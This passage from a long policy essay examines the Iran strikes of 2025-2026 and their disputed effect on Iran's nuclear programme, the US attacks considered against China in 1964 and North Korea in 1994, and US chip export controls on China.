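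The second war began while Iran and the United States were negotiating. Its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. They also targeted military bases, missile factories and what was left of the nuclear programme, a much broader range than in June 2025. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and it blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for about a fifth of the world's oil.

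The campaign's nuclear strikes focused on weaponisation. In early March, strikes hit two access points to the underground plant at Natanz, according to Reuters' *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says* (2026). Israel also bombed Min Zadai, a partly underground complex where it said scientists were developing weapon components, and two universities linked to military research. The Jerusalem Post reported that Albright's institute had found little new damage at the enrichment plants, which were already in ruins.

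A truce in April did not lead to a settlement, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. The two countries signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships. By November the two sides were exchanging proposals through Qatar and Pakistan. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment, while Iran was willing to discuss the uranium but refused to send it abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

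On 1 December Trump said he no longer thought an agreement was necessary. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that on 4 December Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until Iran's seven conditions were met in full. Trump said the same day that it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. Attacks on ships and the American blockade continued.

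### What the damage estimates measure

Published estimates of how far the bombing set back Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to two years or more. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things.

An early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, leaked within days of the June 2025 strikes. The DIA estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months. Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that the assessment reportedly drew on intercepted messages, and that Iranian officers may have sent their leaders false reports playing down the damage. If they did, the DIA's estimate was too low. But the claim about false reports came from an unnamed Israeli source, and Israel had an interest in making the strikes look successful. The Pentagon later said the strikes had set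 Iran back by up to two years.

In May 2026, Reuters reported an intelligence estimate that Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb before June 2025, and nine months to a year after the strikes. The strikes therefore added about six months. Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* describes the Pentagon's two years as double the figure in the Reuters report, but the Pentagon's figure is the delay caused by the strikes, while the Reuters figure is the total time Iran would need. The Pentagon's upper estimate of the delay is about four times the intelligence agencies' estimate. The agencies' six months is much closer to the leaked DIA estimate that the White House had dismissed.

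The same sources told Reuters that after two months of war in 2026, the estimate was still nine months to a year. The estimate is the time Iran would need from the day it started, so it stays the same if Iran does nothing and its abilities don't change. The agencies evidently thought the new attacks had done little to reduce those abilities. American aircraft had mostly bombed conventional forces, and few nuclear targets remained that they could safely destroy.

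Albright's institute disagreed, concluding that the strikes had destroyed at least six nuclear-related sites and perhaps three more, according to Vilches Arguello (2026), in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. Before June 2025, intelligence assessments had rated Iran's chance of building a weapon in under six months as high. By May 2026, the institute rated the chance as low even over one or two years, because Iran had lost experienced people and equipment as well as buildings. Albright told Reuters that bombs cannot destroy knowledge but can destroy know-how, the practical skill of making a device that works.

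This objection to the intelligence estimate is reasonable, since a schedule that assumes everything goes well may not reflect a high risk of failure. But satellite images can't show whether Iran moved its equipment before the strikes, and Iran could see American forces building up in the region for weeks. The institute also relied partly on the Israeli military to identify which sites belonged to a weapons programme. The institute's finding that weaponisation suffered serious damage is credible, but its estimate of the odds is much less certain.

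| Assessment | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, June 2025 | Delay caused by the first strikes | A few months |
| Pentagon, 2025 | Delay caused by the first strikes | Up to two years |
| INSS, 2025 | Equipment lost at Natanz | About 15,000 centrifuges |
| American intelligence, May 2026 | Time Iran would need to build a bomb | Nine months to a year, up from three to six months |
| Albright's institute, May 2026 | Chance that Iran could complete a weapon | Low, even over one or two years |

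Later assessments remained divided. In August 2026, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year, and perhaps substantially less, according to Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. Grossi said the strikes had significantly rolled back the programme but warned that major problems remained.

If the American intelligence view is right, the twelve-day campaign in 2025 added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon, and the 2026 war added nothing that the agencies could detect by May. The 2026 war had cost the United States an estimated $48.3 billion by November, killed thousands of people and kept oil prices more than 30 per cent above their pre-war level. Its nuclear results are not the only measure of it, because it had other aims, including overthrowing Iran's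 government. But American leaders repeatedly named the nuclear programme as a main reason for fighting.

### Why one bomb is easier than a programme

To restore what it had in early 2025, Iran would have to replace roughly 22,000 centrifuges, the workshops that made them, and the plants that turned uranium into gas and back into metal. This would probably take years, even without further attacks. Satellite images from August 2026 showed no clear attempt to rebuild the centrifuge factories above ground.

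Iran would need little further enrichment to make one bomb, because it had already done most of the work. Producing the 25 kg of more highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb takes about 56 units of separative work when starting from 44 kg at 60 per cent and leaving waste that is still 20 per cent enriched, compared with 4,800 when starting from natural uranium. At 44 kg per bomb, Iran's 440.9 kg would be enough for ten, which matches the IAEA's estimate.

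Suppose that Iran had 100 advanced centrifuges in a hidden workshop, each doing five units of work a year. Together they would do 500 units a year, so the first bomb's uranium would take

56 ÷ 500 = 0.11 years, or about 41 days.

Enriching enough uranium for all ten bombs would take a little over 13 months. The Arms Control Association likewise estimated that Iran could enrich enough for one bomb within weeks if it recovered its uranium and had about 100 advanced centrifuges.

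A hundred centrifuges are less than half of one per cent of the number the strikes disabled. Destroying 99 per cent of Iran's centrifuges would therefore cripple its large-scale uranium enrichment but might hardly delay its first bomb. Nobody outside Iran has shown that it has a workshop with a hundred centrifuges, but the gap in the IAEA's centrifuge records means that nobody can rule one out.

Iran would also have to recover the uranium. Albright's institute thinks 265 to 287 kg of it may be buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 kg at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Grossi's figure for Isfahan was a little over 200 kg, which is still enough for about five bombs. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank, so workers could move it without heavy vehicles once they got in. American intelligence reportedly believes Iranians can still reach the Isfahan store through a narrow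 opening.

Once it had weapons-grade gas, Iran would have to turn it into metal, shape the core, and build and test the explosive parts. Damage to Iran's capacity for this weaponisation work may therefore matter more for the first bomb than the loss of the large centrifuge halls, though the halls drew most of the attention in 2025. A crude bomb would be of limited use if Iran could not deliver it, and none of the estimates above covers how soon Iran could put a reliable warhead on a missile.

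### What inspectors no longer know

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. The agency stopped inspections when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. This account comes from the IAEA's report of November 2026, published in Persian as Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

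By then, inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Over the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The IAEA could not verify the location or condition of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or of about 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels. It said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all of this material in peaceful use. Tabnak pointed out that being unable to rule out diversion is different from finding it.

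The enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing is a particular worry. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is, whether it works or whether it contains nuclear material. It may be an empty hall, or an air strike may have wrecked it. But if it survived with even a few centrifuges inside, Iran might have the centrifuges and the uranium in one place.

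At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Grossi took a softer line and proposed restoring inspections in small steps.

Losing the inspectors may have cancelled much of the time that the strikes gained. The warning outsiders get is roughly

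warning = time Iran needs to build a bomb − time before others notice

In early 2025, inspectors would have noticed missing uranium within days, leaving outsiders most of the three to six months Iran then needed to respond. If Iran now needs nine to twelve months, but outsiders take six months to notice that it has started, they would again have three to six months to respond, and the strikes would have given them no extra warning.

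That example is only illustrative, and it may be too pessimistic. Satellites monitor Isfahan closely and might detect any attempt to dig out the uranium at once. Inspections could also have missed months of secret work on a weapon design before Iran touched the uranium. But inspectors could count and weigh the material, whereas a satellite can only show that someone has visited the tunnels.

### Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out

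Iran says the IAEA failed it. The foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, accused Grossi and the Board of taking improper positions on the attacks. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wanted the agency to condemn the attacks and write rules for inspecting nuclear sites after a military attack. He refused to admit inspectors to the bombed sites until it had done so.

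Grossi had in fact told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities break international law and should never happen. He also insisted that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires one. Iran's demand for new rules is easier to defend. The IAEA itself acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, and ordinary procedures were not written for collapsed tunnels and unexploded bombs. Those dangers might justify delaying inspectors' access to Fordow, but they don't explain why Iran would not tell inspectors where its uranium is.

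Iran's official statements in 2026 stopped short of a complete break with the IAEA. In June, Baghaei said cooperation would continue under the framework set by Iran's Supreme National Security Council and denied any new commitments (Press TV, *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision*, 2026). Iran also continued to admit inspectors to Bushehr.

Iran also has a security motive for secrecy. A full account of what survived would help Israel and the United States choose their next targets, even if the IAEA did not intend that. Secrecy also helps Iran in negotiations, because other states have to consider that it may still be able to build a bomb. Iran could have both motives without having decided to build one.

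### Whether Iran is now more likely to build a bomb

By August 2026, satellite images showed no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment or tried to retrieve the uranium from its tunnels. This is evidence that the strikes had not set off an open rush for a bomb, even though two wars had given Iran strong reason to want a deterrent. Albright has rejected the claim that Iran came out of the war stronger (Iran International, *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war*, 2026).

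The attacks may also have made rushing to build a weapon look too dangerous to Iran's leaders. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, argued that destroying Iran's air defences had reduced the nuclear threat, because Iran could no longer protect its sites if it tried to build a weapon. Iran's leaders also know how thoroughly foreign intelligence has penetrated their country. If they expect to be found out and bombed before they finish, they might gain nothing by starting.

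Iran's wish for a bomb has probably also grown. For years Iran stayed near the threshold, apparently hoping to gain some of a weapon's deterrent value without the penalties for building one. Israel and the United States attacked it anyway, both times during talks with Washington. The second war killed the leader who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Araghchi has asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and went back to war.

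Iran's refusal to give up its uranium fits that view. The secretary of the Supreme National Security Council repeated that the material would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. But Iran needs the uranium to bargain for relief from sanctions and the blockade, so it would want to keep it even if it never intended to build a weapon. Iran's burying of tunnel entrances is just as hard to interpret, because it protects the uranium from a commando raid, which American officials have considered, but makes the uranium harder for Iran to retrieve.

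The war may have given Iran a substitute for a bomb. It could seriously harm the United States and the world economy by closing the Strait of Hormuz, without crossing the nuclear threshold. How much this reduces Iran's desire for a weapon depends on whether its leaders think it protects them. The ability to close the strait did not prevent the February attack, and nine months later Israeli leaders were still considering another.

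The strikes probably made Iran more willing to build a bomb but less able to build one soon. Both changes are hard to measure, and they could cancel each other out. The lack of visible activity is weaker evidence that Iran is not building a bomb than it would have been in early 2025, because satellites might not detect a small team with 100 centrifuges underground. Iran kept enough uranium for ten bombs through both campaigns, and as of December 2026 no agreement limited what it could do with that uranium and no inspectors could confirm where it was.

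## China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994: attacks considered and not made

American leaders seriously considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, and North Korea's in 1994. They held back each time, and both countries went on to test a bomb. These cases show what can follow when a state lets a hostile developer cross the threshold and then relies on deterrence. Neither country has used a nuclear weapon in war or fought the United States openly since its first test. But China's bomb gave its neighbours a reason to want their own, and North Korea has built dozens of warheads.

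### What Kennedy's advisers studied

In January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan, Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale effort to build a Chinese bomb. The Soviet Union helped at first, then began to withdraw its aid in 1959. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62, April 25*, by mid-1960 China could probably have continued the work even if all Soviet aid had stopped.

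One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000). In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act.

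That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. They included diplomacy, sabotage by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, a blockade, air strikes, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memo, thought open force unrealistic because China might retaliate, and might not keep its word even if it signed the ban under pressure. He thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and quick Chinese compliance.

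Kennedy therefore tried to recruit the Soviet Union, which had quarrelled with China. In May 1963 Bundy suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that they talk privately about the problem, but Dobrynin complained instead about American plans for a shared NATO missile force. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's programme or accept American action. Historians still disagree about whether "action" meant a military strike. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". He also could hardly plot against another communist state without damaging his standing among the rest.

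One of the wilder ideas was an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities, which Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, mentioned in his diary entry about a White House meeting in June 1963. The official published record omits the passage, according to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, later Taiwan's leader, came to Washington to propose commando raids. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, a nuclear site deep inside China, without being shot down. He didn't want another operation based on hope, like the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The two sides still agreed to study the idea. In December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required many sorties,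 and the Chiefs suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Bundy later dismissed all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The Joint Chiefs' plan makes that hard to accept, though nobody has found evidence that Kennedy decided to attack.

### The case for living with a Chinese bomb

In late 1963 Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, became the first American official to carefully analyse what a nuclear China would do and what an attack would achieve.

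In October 1963 Johnson argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. American forces could strike China without China being able to strike back at the United States, so Chinese leaders were very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland came under serious attack. A bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against such an attack, according to the study (quoted by the National Security Archive). Johnson expected China to keep doing what it already did, such as probing borders and backing revolutionaries. He concluded that "present policies require no change" (quoted in The Diplomat, *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China*, 2017).

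He took the political danger more seriously. China's neighbours might be frightened enough to loosen their ties with the United States, so he wanted Washington to reassure them and keep enough conventional forces nearby to help them without using nuclear weapons.

Johnson argued, in effect, that H in the earlier test, the harm from a rival that has crossed the threshold, was small. Bundy and an aide complained in April 1964 that a summary of Johnson's work "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed the argument that December and objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. He also thought Johnson had undervalued the effect that destroying China's programme would have on other countries' nuclear plans.

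Johnson's second study, finished in April 1964, examined ways to attack the sites and the likely consequences. American bombers would need too many sorties to destroy them completely. The United States had no agents in China who could do it from the ground, and Taiwan's air force couldn't destroy them. A team of 100 Nationalist saboteurs could badly damage one site, but the attackers would probably have to hit several at almost the same time. Success would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps discourage Japan from building one. But Johnson expected it to delay China by only four or five years, after which China would have rebuilt, probably underground and behind better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He recommended keeping the option in case China started a war.

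### Whether a strike on China would have worked

Johnson's estimate of four or five years deserves little confidence, because American intelligence analysts had wrongly assumed that China would use plutonium in its first bomb, as the other nuclear powers had.

| Question | What American analysts believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Material for the first bomb | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium |
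| The plant at Baotou | A small reactor making plutonium | A factory for nuclear fuel components and a uranium compound used in enrichment |
| The plant at Lanzhou | Unfinished, and perhaps impossible to finish | Making weapons-grade uranium by January 1964 |
| Date of the first test, as estimated in August 1964 | After the end of 1964 | 16 October 1964 |

The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24* acknowledges "substantial" gaps in what analysts knew. Analysts had also overestimated China's progress. In early 1961 Air Force intelligence thought China might test a bomb that year, as Burr and Richelson (2001) note in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*.

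Kennedy had asked about the site at Baotou, and Johnson thought saboteurs could destroy it. Wrecking it would have interrupted the supply of material for enrichment but left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou running. A larger attack that included Lanzhou would have done much more damage, and in 1963 it might have delayed the bomb by years. By September 1964 it was too late to prevent the first test that way, because workers at another site, Jiuquan, had assembled the device with its uranium core on 19 August. To stop the test, the attackers would have had to find that device, though bombing Lanzhou would still have limited how many more bombs China could build.

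### The decision to let China test

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test a nuclear weapon was better than making an unprovoked attack alone. They left open the options of bombing the nuclear sites if war broke out for other reasons and of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. The president agreed the same day. Ten days later Bundy raised the idea of joint action with Dobrynin again, and the Soviet ambassador replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower.

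The president had several reasons to hold back, and the records don't show which mattered most. He was weeks from an election, running as the peace candidate. He wanted to keep the war in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. He had also received a summary of Robert Johnson's work, although nobody knows how closely he read it.

On 29 September the State Department announced that a test might come soon, which made it less of a surprise. Most governments reacted calmly after China exploded its bomb on 16 October, but Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, demanded an attack on the mainland's nuclear sites before China could deliver its weapons. The United States offered him the usual assurances about its own nuclear forces and tightened controls on exports that might help China's programme.

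### The Soviet Union's turn in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union faced the problem that Khrushchev had refused to discuss. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Burr's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (2001) reports that about 50 Soviet soldiers died. Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) argues that Mao wanted to deter further Soviet pressure by showing that China would fight. Soviet leaders saw the ambush only as aggression, and on 15 March Soviet forces fought back with tanks, artillery and rockets.

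The Soviet Union then offered to negotiate while making nuclear threats in radio broadcasts and newspapers. It denied the threats whenever anyone asked, and China dismissed them at first. In August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers near the border with Kazakhstan. Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The State Department called the question a curiosity and put the chance of an attack at less than fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

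On 27 August the head of the CIA told reporters that the Soviet Union had been sounding out foreign governments about a strike. Chinese leaders now believed the threat and soon agreed to talks, but then convinced themselves that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October Mao and other leaders had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. The border talks opened that month and ended the nuclear crisis, though a settlement took more than a decade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

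The crisis is weak evidence that even a small arsenal protects its owner, though people often cite it as proof. State Department analysts gave three reasons why the Soviet Union would probably hold back: it couldn't be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, China could rebuild, and an attack might start a long war. Only the first depended on China's having the bomb. Gerson shows that China had little confidence in its few weapons and relied mainly on its huge army and the prospect of an endless ground war. Soviet leaders also may never have meant to attack. Burr leaves open the possibility that Davydov's question was part of a campaign to intimidate China, in which case there may have been no attack to deter.

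Nuclear weapons did not prevent smaller clashes between China and the Soviet Union. China killed Soviet soldiers despite the Soviet Union's vastly larger arsenal, and the Soviet Union killed Chinese soldiers and forced China into talks even though China had the bomb. Sutyagin, in *The Role Of Nuclear Weapons And Its Possible Future Missions*, thinks the 1964 test made China far more confident in dealing with the Soviet Union. That may be true of its diplomacy, but Gerson found no sign that China's arsenal influenced its decision to attack at Zhenbao. The Soviet military build-up and the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia explain that decision better.

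### China's conduct as a nuclear power

Kennedy's worst fears did not come true. China did not begin a campaign of conquest, and within eight years of the test Nixon was in Beijing looking for an ally against the Soviet Union. China invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it used conventional forces and withdrew within weeks. It kept its nuclear arsenal small for decades but has recently expanded it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025 and was adding about 100 a year.

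Robert Johnson's forecast of China's own behaviour was therefore accurate for a long time, but Rathjens was right to worry about other countries. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly because of China, and Pakistan built its bomb because of India. Taiwan's programme also followed China's test. China is widely believed to have given Pakistan a tested bomb design and highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. American deterrence was meant to prevent Chinese attacks and offered no obvious way to prevent such transfers.

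But a strike in 1964 might not have prevented any of this. If Johnson's estimate was right, China would still have tested in 1968 or 1969, several years before India. Burr and Richelson conclude in their 2000 article that an attack would "undoubtedly" have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, given the poor intelligence and the risk of war, but "undoubtedly" is too strong because nobody tried it.

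### The plan to bomb Yongbyon

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium at its Yongbyon nuclear centre than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The CIA thought North Korea probably already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

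The crisis came in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor. This destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The rods held another 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for about five bombs, and North Korea could begin separating it once the rods had cooled for a few months. It was also building two larger reactors that could eventually have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

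William Perry, the American defence secretary, had a plan drawn up to destroy the reactor and the reprocessing plant with precision weapons. He was confident that the strike would succeed without spreading much radiation, but he thought a war would probably follow. North Korea had thousands of guns and rocket launchers near the border, some within range of Seoul, and it had threatened to turn the city into a sea of fire.

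In May American commanders told President Clinton that a war would cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, in addition to civilian casualties. General Gary Luck, the commander in South Korea, thought that as many as a million people could die. These estimates were for a full-scale war, and nobody could say how likely a limited strike was to start one. Even a one-in-ten chance would have meant about 54,000 expected military casualties. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later said that he had opposed a strike.

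Perry kept the strike in reserve and recommended sanctions, along with more American troops to deter a North Korean response. North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. On 16 June Clinton was meeting his advisers to discuss the reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Carter said North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, had agreed to freeze the programme and negotiate.

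The strike would probably have stopped plutonium production. The main plants at Yongbyon stood above ground, and the United States knew where they were. But it did not know where any separated plutonium was, so North Korea might have kept enough for a bomb or two. North Korea might also have turned to centrifuges, as Iraq did after losing Osirak, and A. Q. Khan was willing to sell them.

### What the Agreed Framework froze

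The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea shut down the small reactor and the reprocessing plant, stopped building the two larger reactors and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. Workers sealed the 8,000 rods in canisters for eventual removal. In return, an international consortium would build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and the United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. North Korea did not have to account fully for its earlier plutonium until the new reactors were well advanced, or dismantle its old plants until the new reactors were finished.

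The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years. The small reactor could make roughly 6 kg a year, so the freeze prevented about 48 kg of production, enough for perhaps eight bombs. Its effect on the unfinished reactors mattered more, because they decayed so badly in that time that North Korea never completed them. The United States paid about $400 million of the cost, mostly for oil.

North Korea cheated, however, and by the late 1990s was buying centrifuge technology from Khan's network. In October 2002 American officials confronted it about a secret enrichment programme. They said its negotiators had admitted to one, which North Korea denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty the next month and separated the plutonium from the stored rods during 2003. In October 2006 it tested a bomb with a yield of less than a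 kiloton.

Critics of the agreement say North Korea was paid to stop one programme while it started another. Defenders say the United States was slow to deliver the reactors and lift sanctions, and that President George W. Bush had named North Korea part of an "axis of evil" months before the agreement broke down. North Korea did cheat, but ending the oil shipments was a poor response, because enrichment was probably years from producing a bomb, while the canisters held enough plutonium for several. Once the freeze ended, North Korea could use that plutonium within months, and the United States had no better plan for stopping it than it had in 1994.

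### Deterring an armed North Korea

North Korea tested five more bombs between 2009 and 2017. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. SIPRI estimated that it had around 50 warheads in January 2025 and enough material for up to 40 more. In September 2025 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, cited estimates that North Korea held as much as 2,000 kg of highly enriched uranium. At 25 kg per bomb, that would be enough for 80 bombs.

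North Korea has not used a nuclear weapon, and it has not invaded South Korea since the Korean War. Half a century of that peace came before its first nuclear test in 2006, so deterrence was already working before it had a bomb. Deterrence hasn't stopped smaller attacks. In March 2010 a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors, an attack that an international inquiry attributed to North Korea. That November North Korean artillery killed four people on Yeonpyeong Island. These attacks are weak evidence that the bomb made North Korea bolder, because its record before 2006 was worse. In 1969 it shot down an American aircraft with 31 men on board, and in 1987 its agents blew up a South Korean airliner, killing 115.

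The missile programme has grown with little to stop it. North Korea first tested missiles able to reach the United States in 2017 and has since developed solid-fuel versions that it can launch with less warning. It has also sold missiles to several countries in the Middle East and helped Syria build the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Since 2023 it has supplied Russia with shells and ballistic missiles for the war in Ukraine, and in 2024 it sent more than 10,000 troops. A threat to retaliate against an attack does little to prevent sales, because no American president would risk a nuclear war over a shipment of missile parts.

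Deterrence also protects North Korea. The United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, in 2025 and 2026, but has not bombed North Korea. Other governments may conclude that finishing a bomb is safer than stopping just short of one. The contrast is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the guns aimed at Seoul helped protect North Korea before it had a bomb.

### Judging attacks that never took place

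American leaders rejected these attacks because they expected them to go badly. A strike might have gone better with better intelligence and against a weaker country that could not retaliate against a city like Seoul, so the decisions of 1964 and 1994 are weak evidence that every strike would be a mistake. North Korea's arsenal doesn't prove that Clinton should have attacked either, because nobody can know what North Korea would have built after a strike and any war that followed.

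The years of peace since the tests are also weaker evidence for deterrence than they seem. If China's bomb had created a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one from 1964 to 2026 would still have been about 54 per cent (0.99^62). For North Korea, which has had a tested bomb for only 20 years, even a yearly risk of 3 per cent would leave about the same chance of peace so far. The record rules out a very high risk from either country, but peace could have lasted this long by luck even if the arrangement was dangerous.

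## American chip export controls on China

The plans to attack China and North Korea were never carried out, but the United States has been acting against China's AI developers since October 2022. It restricts the chips they can buy, and the machines and parts that Chinese companies need to make their own. This is supply denial on a far larger scale than blocking one French plant in South Korea. It affects every Chinese company that trains advanced AI, and the United States has never specified a capability that they must not reach. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the rules added in December 2024 as aimed at "delaying" China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

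Chips are an obvious target for export controls. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, argues that know-how is very hard to contain, whereas compute is physical and depends on a narrow, specialised supply chain.

### What China cannot easily replace

The controls use four parts of that supply chain. The first is chip design, which the American company Nvidia leads. Compute is often measured against its H100 chip, which began shipping in 2022. Part of Nvidia's advantage is software that keeps thousands of chips working together efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's after Huawei's own engineers failed to complete a training run, according to Epoch AI, an American research organisation that tracks computing trends.

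TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips. The United States bars Chinese designers of advanced AI chips from using foreign factories like TSMC's, and claims this power because the factories depend on American technology. China's best alternative is SMIC, whose leading process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC also has to discard many of the chips it makes with this process, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

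SMIC is stuck there largely because of lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon with light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC uses an older type of machine and prints each fine layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030.

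The fourth part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in quantity. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, showing how much China still depended on foreign suppliers.

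### The rules from 2022 to the end of 2026

The United States restricted some chipmaking equipment and blacklisted Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China. Nvidia designed weaker chips to stay within the limits, and the United States tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States began requiring a licence for it too in April 2025. The United States relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

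The United States did not control exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China until December 2024. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips.

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. A January 2026 rule allowed sales case by case, limited shipments to China to half the quantity sold to American customers, and required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. By May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, report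 that Tencent received permission to buy 150,000 of them, although it was already on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military.

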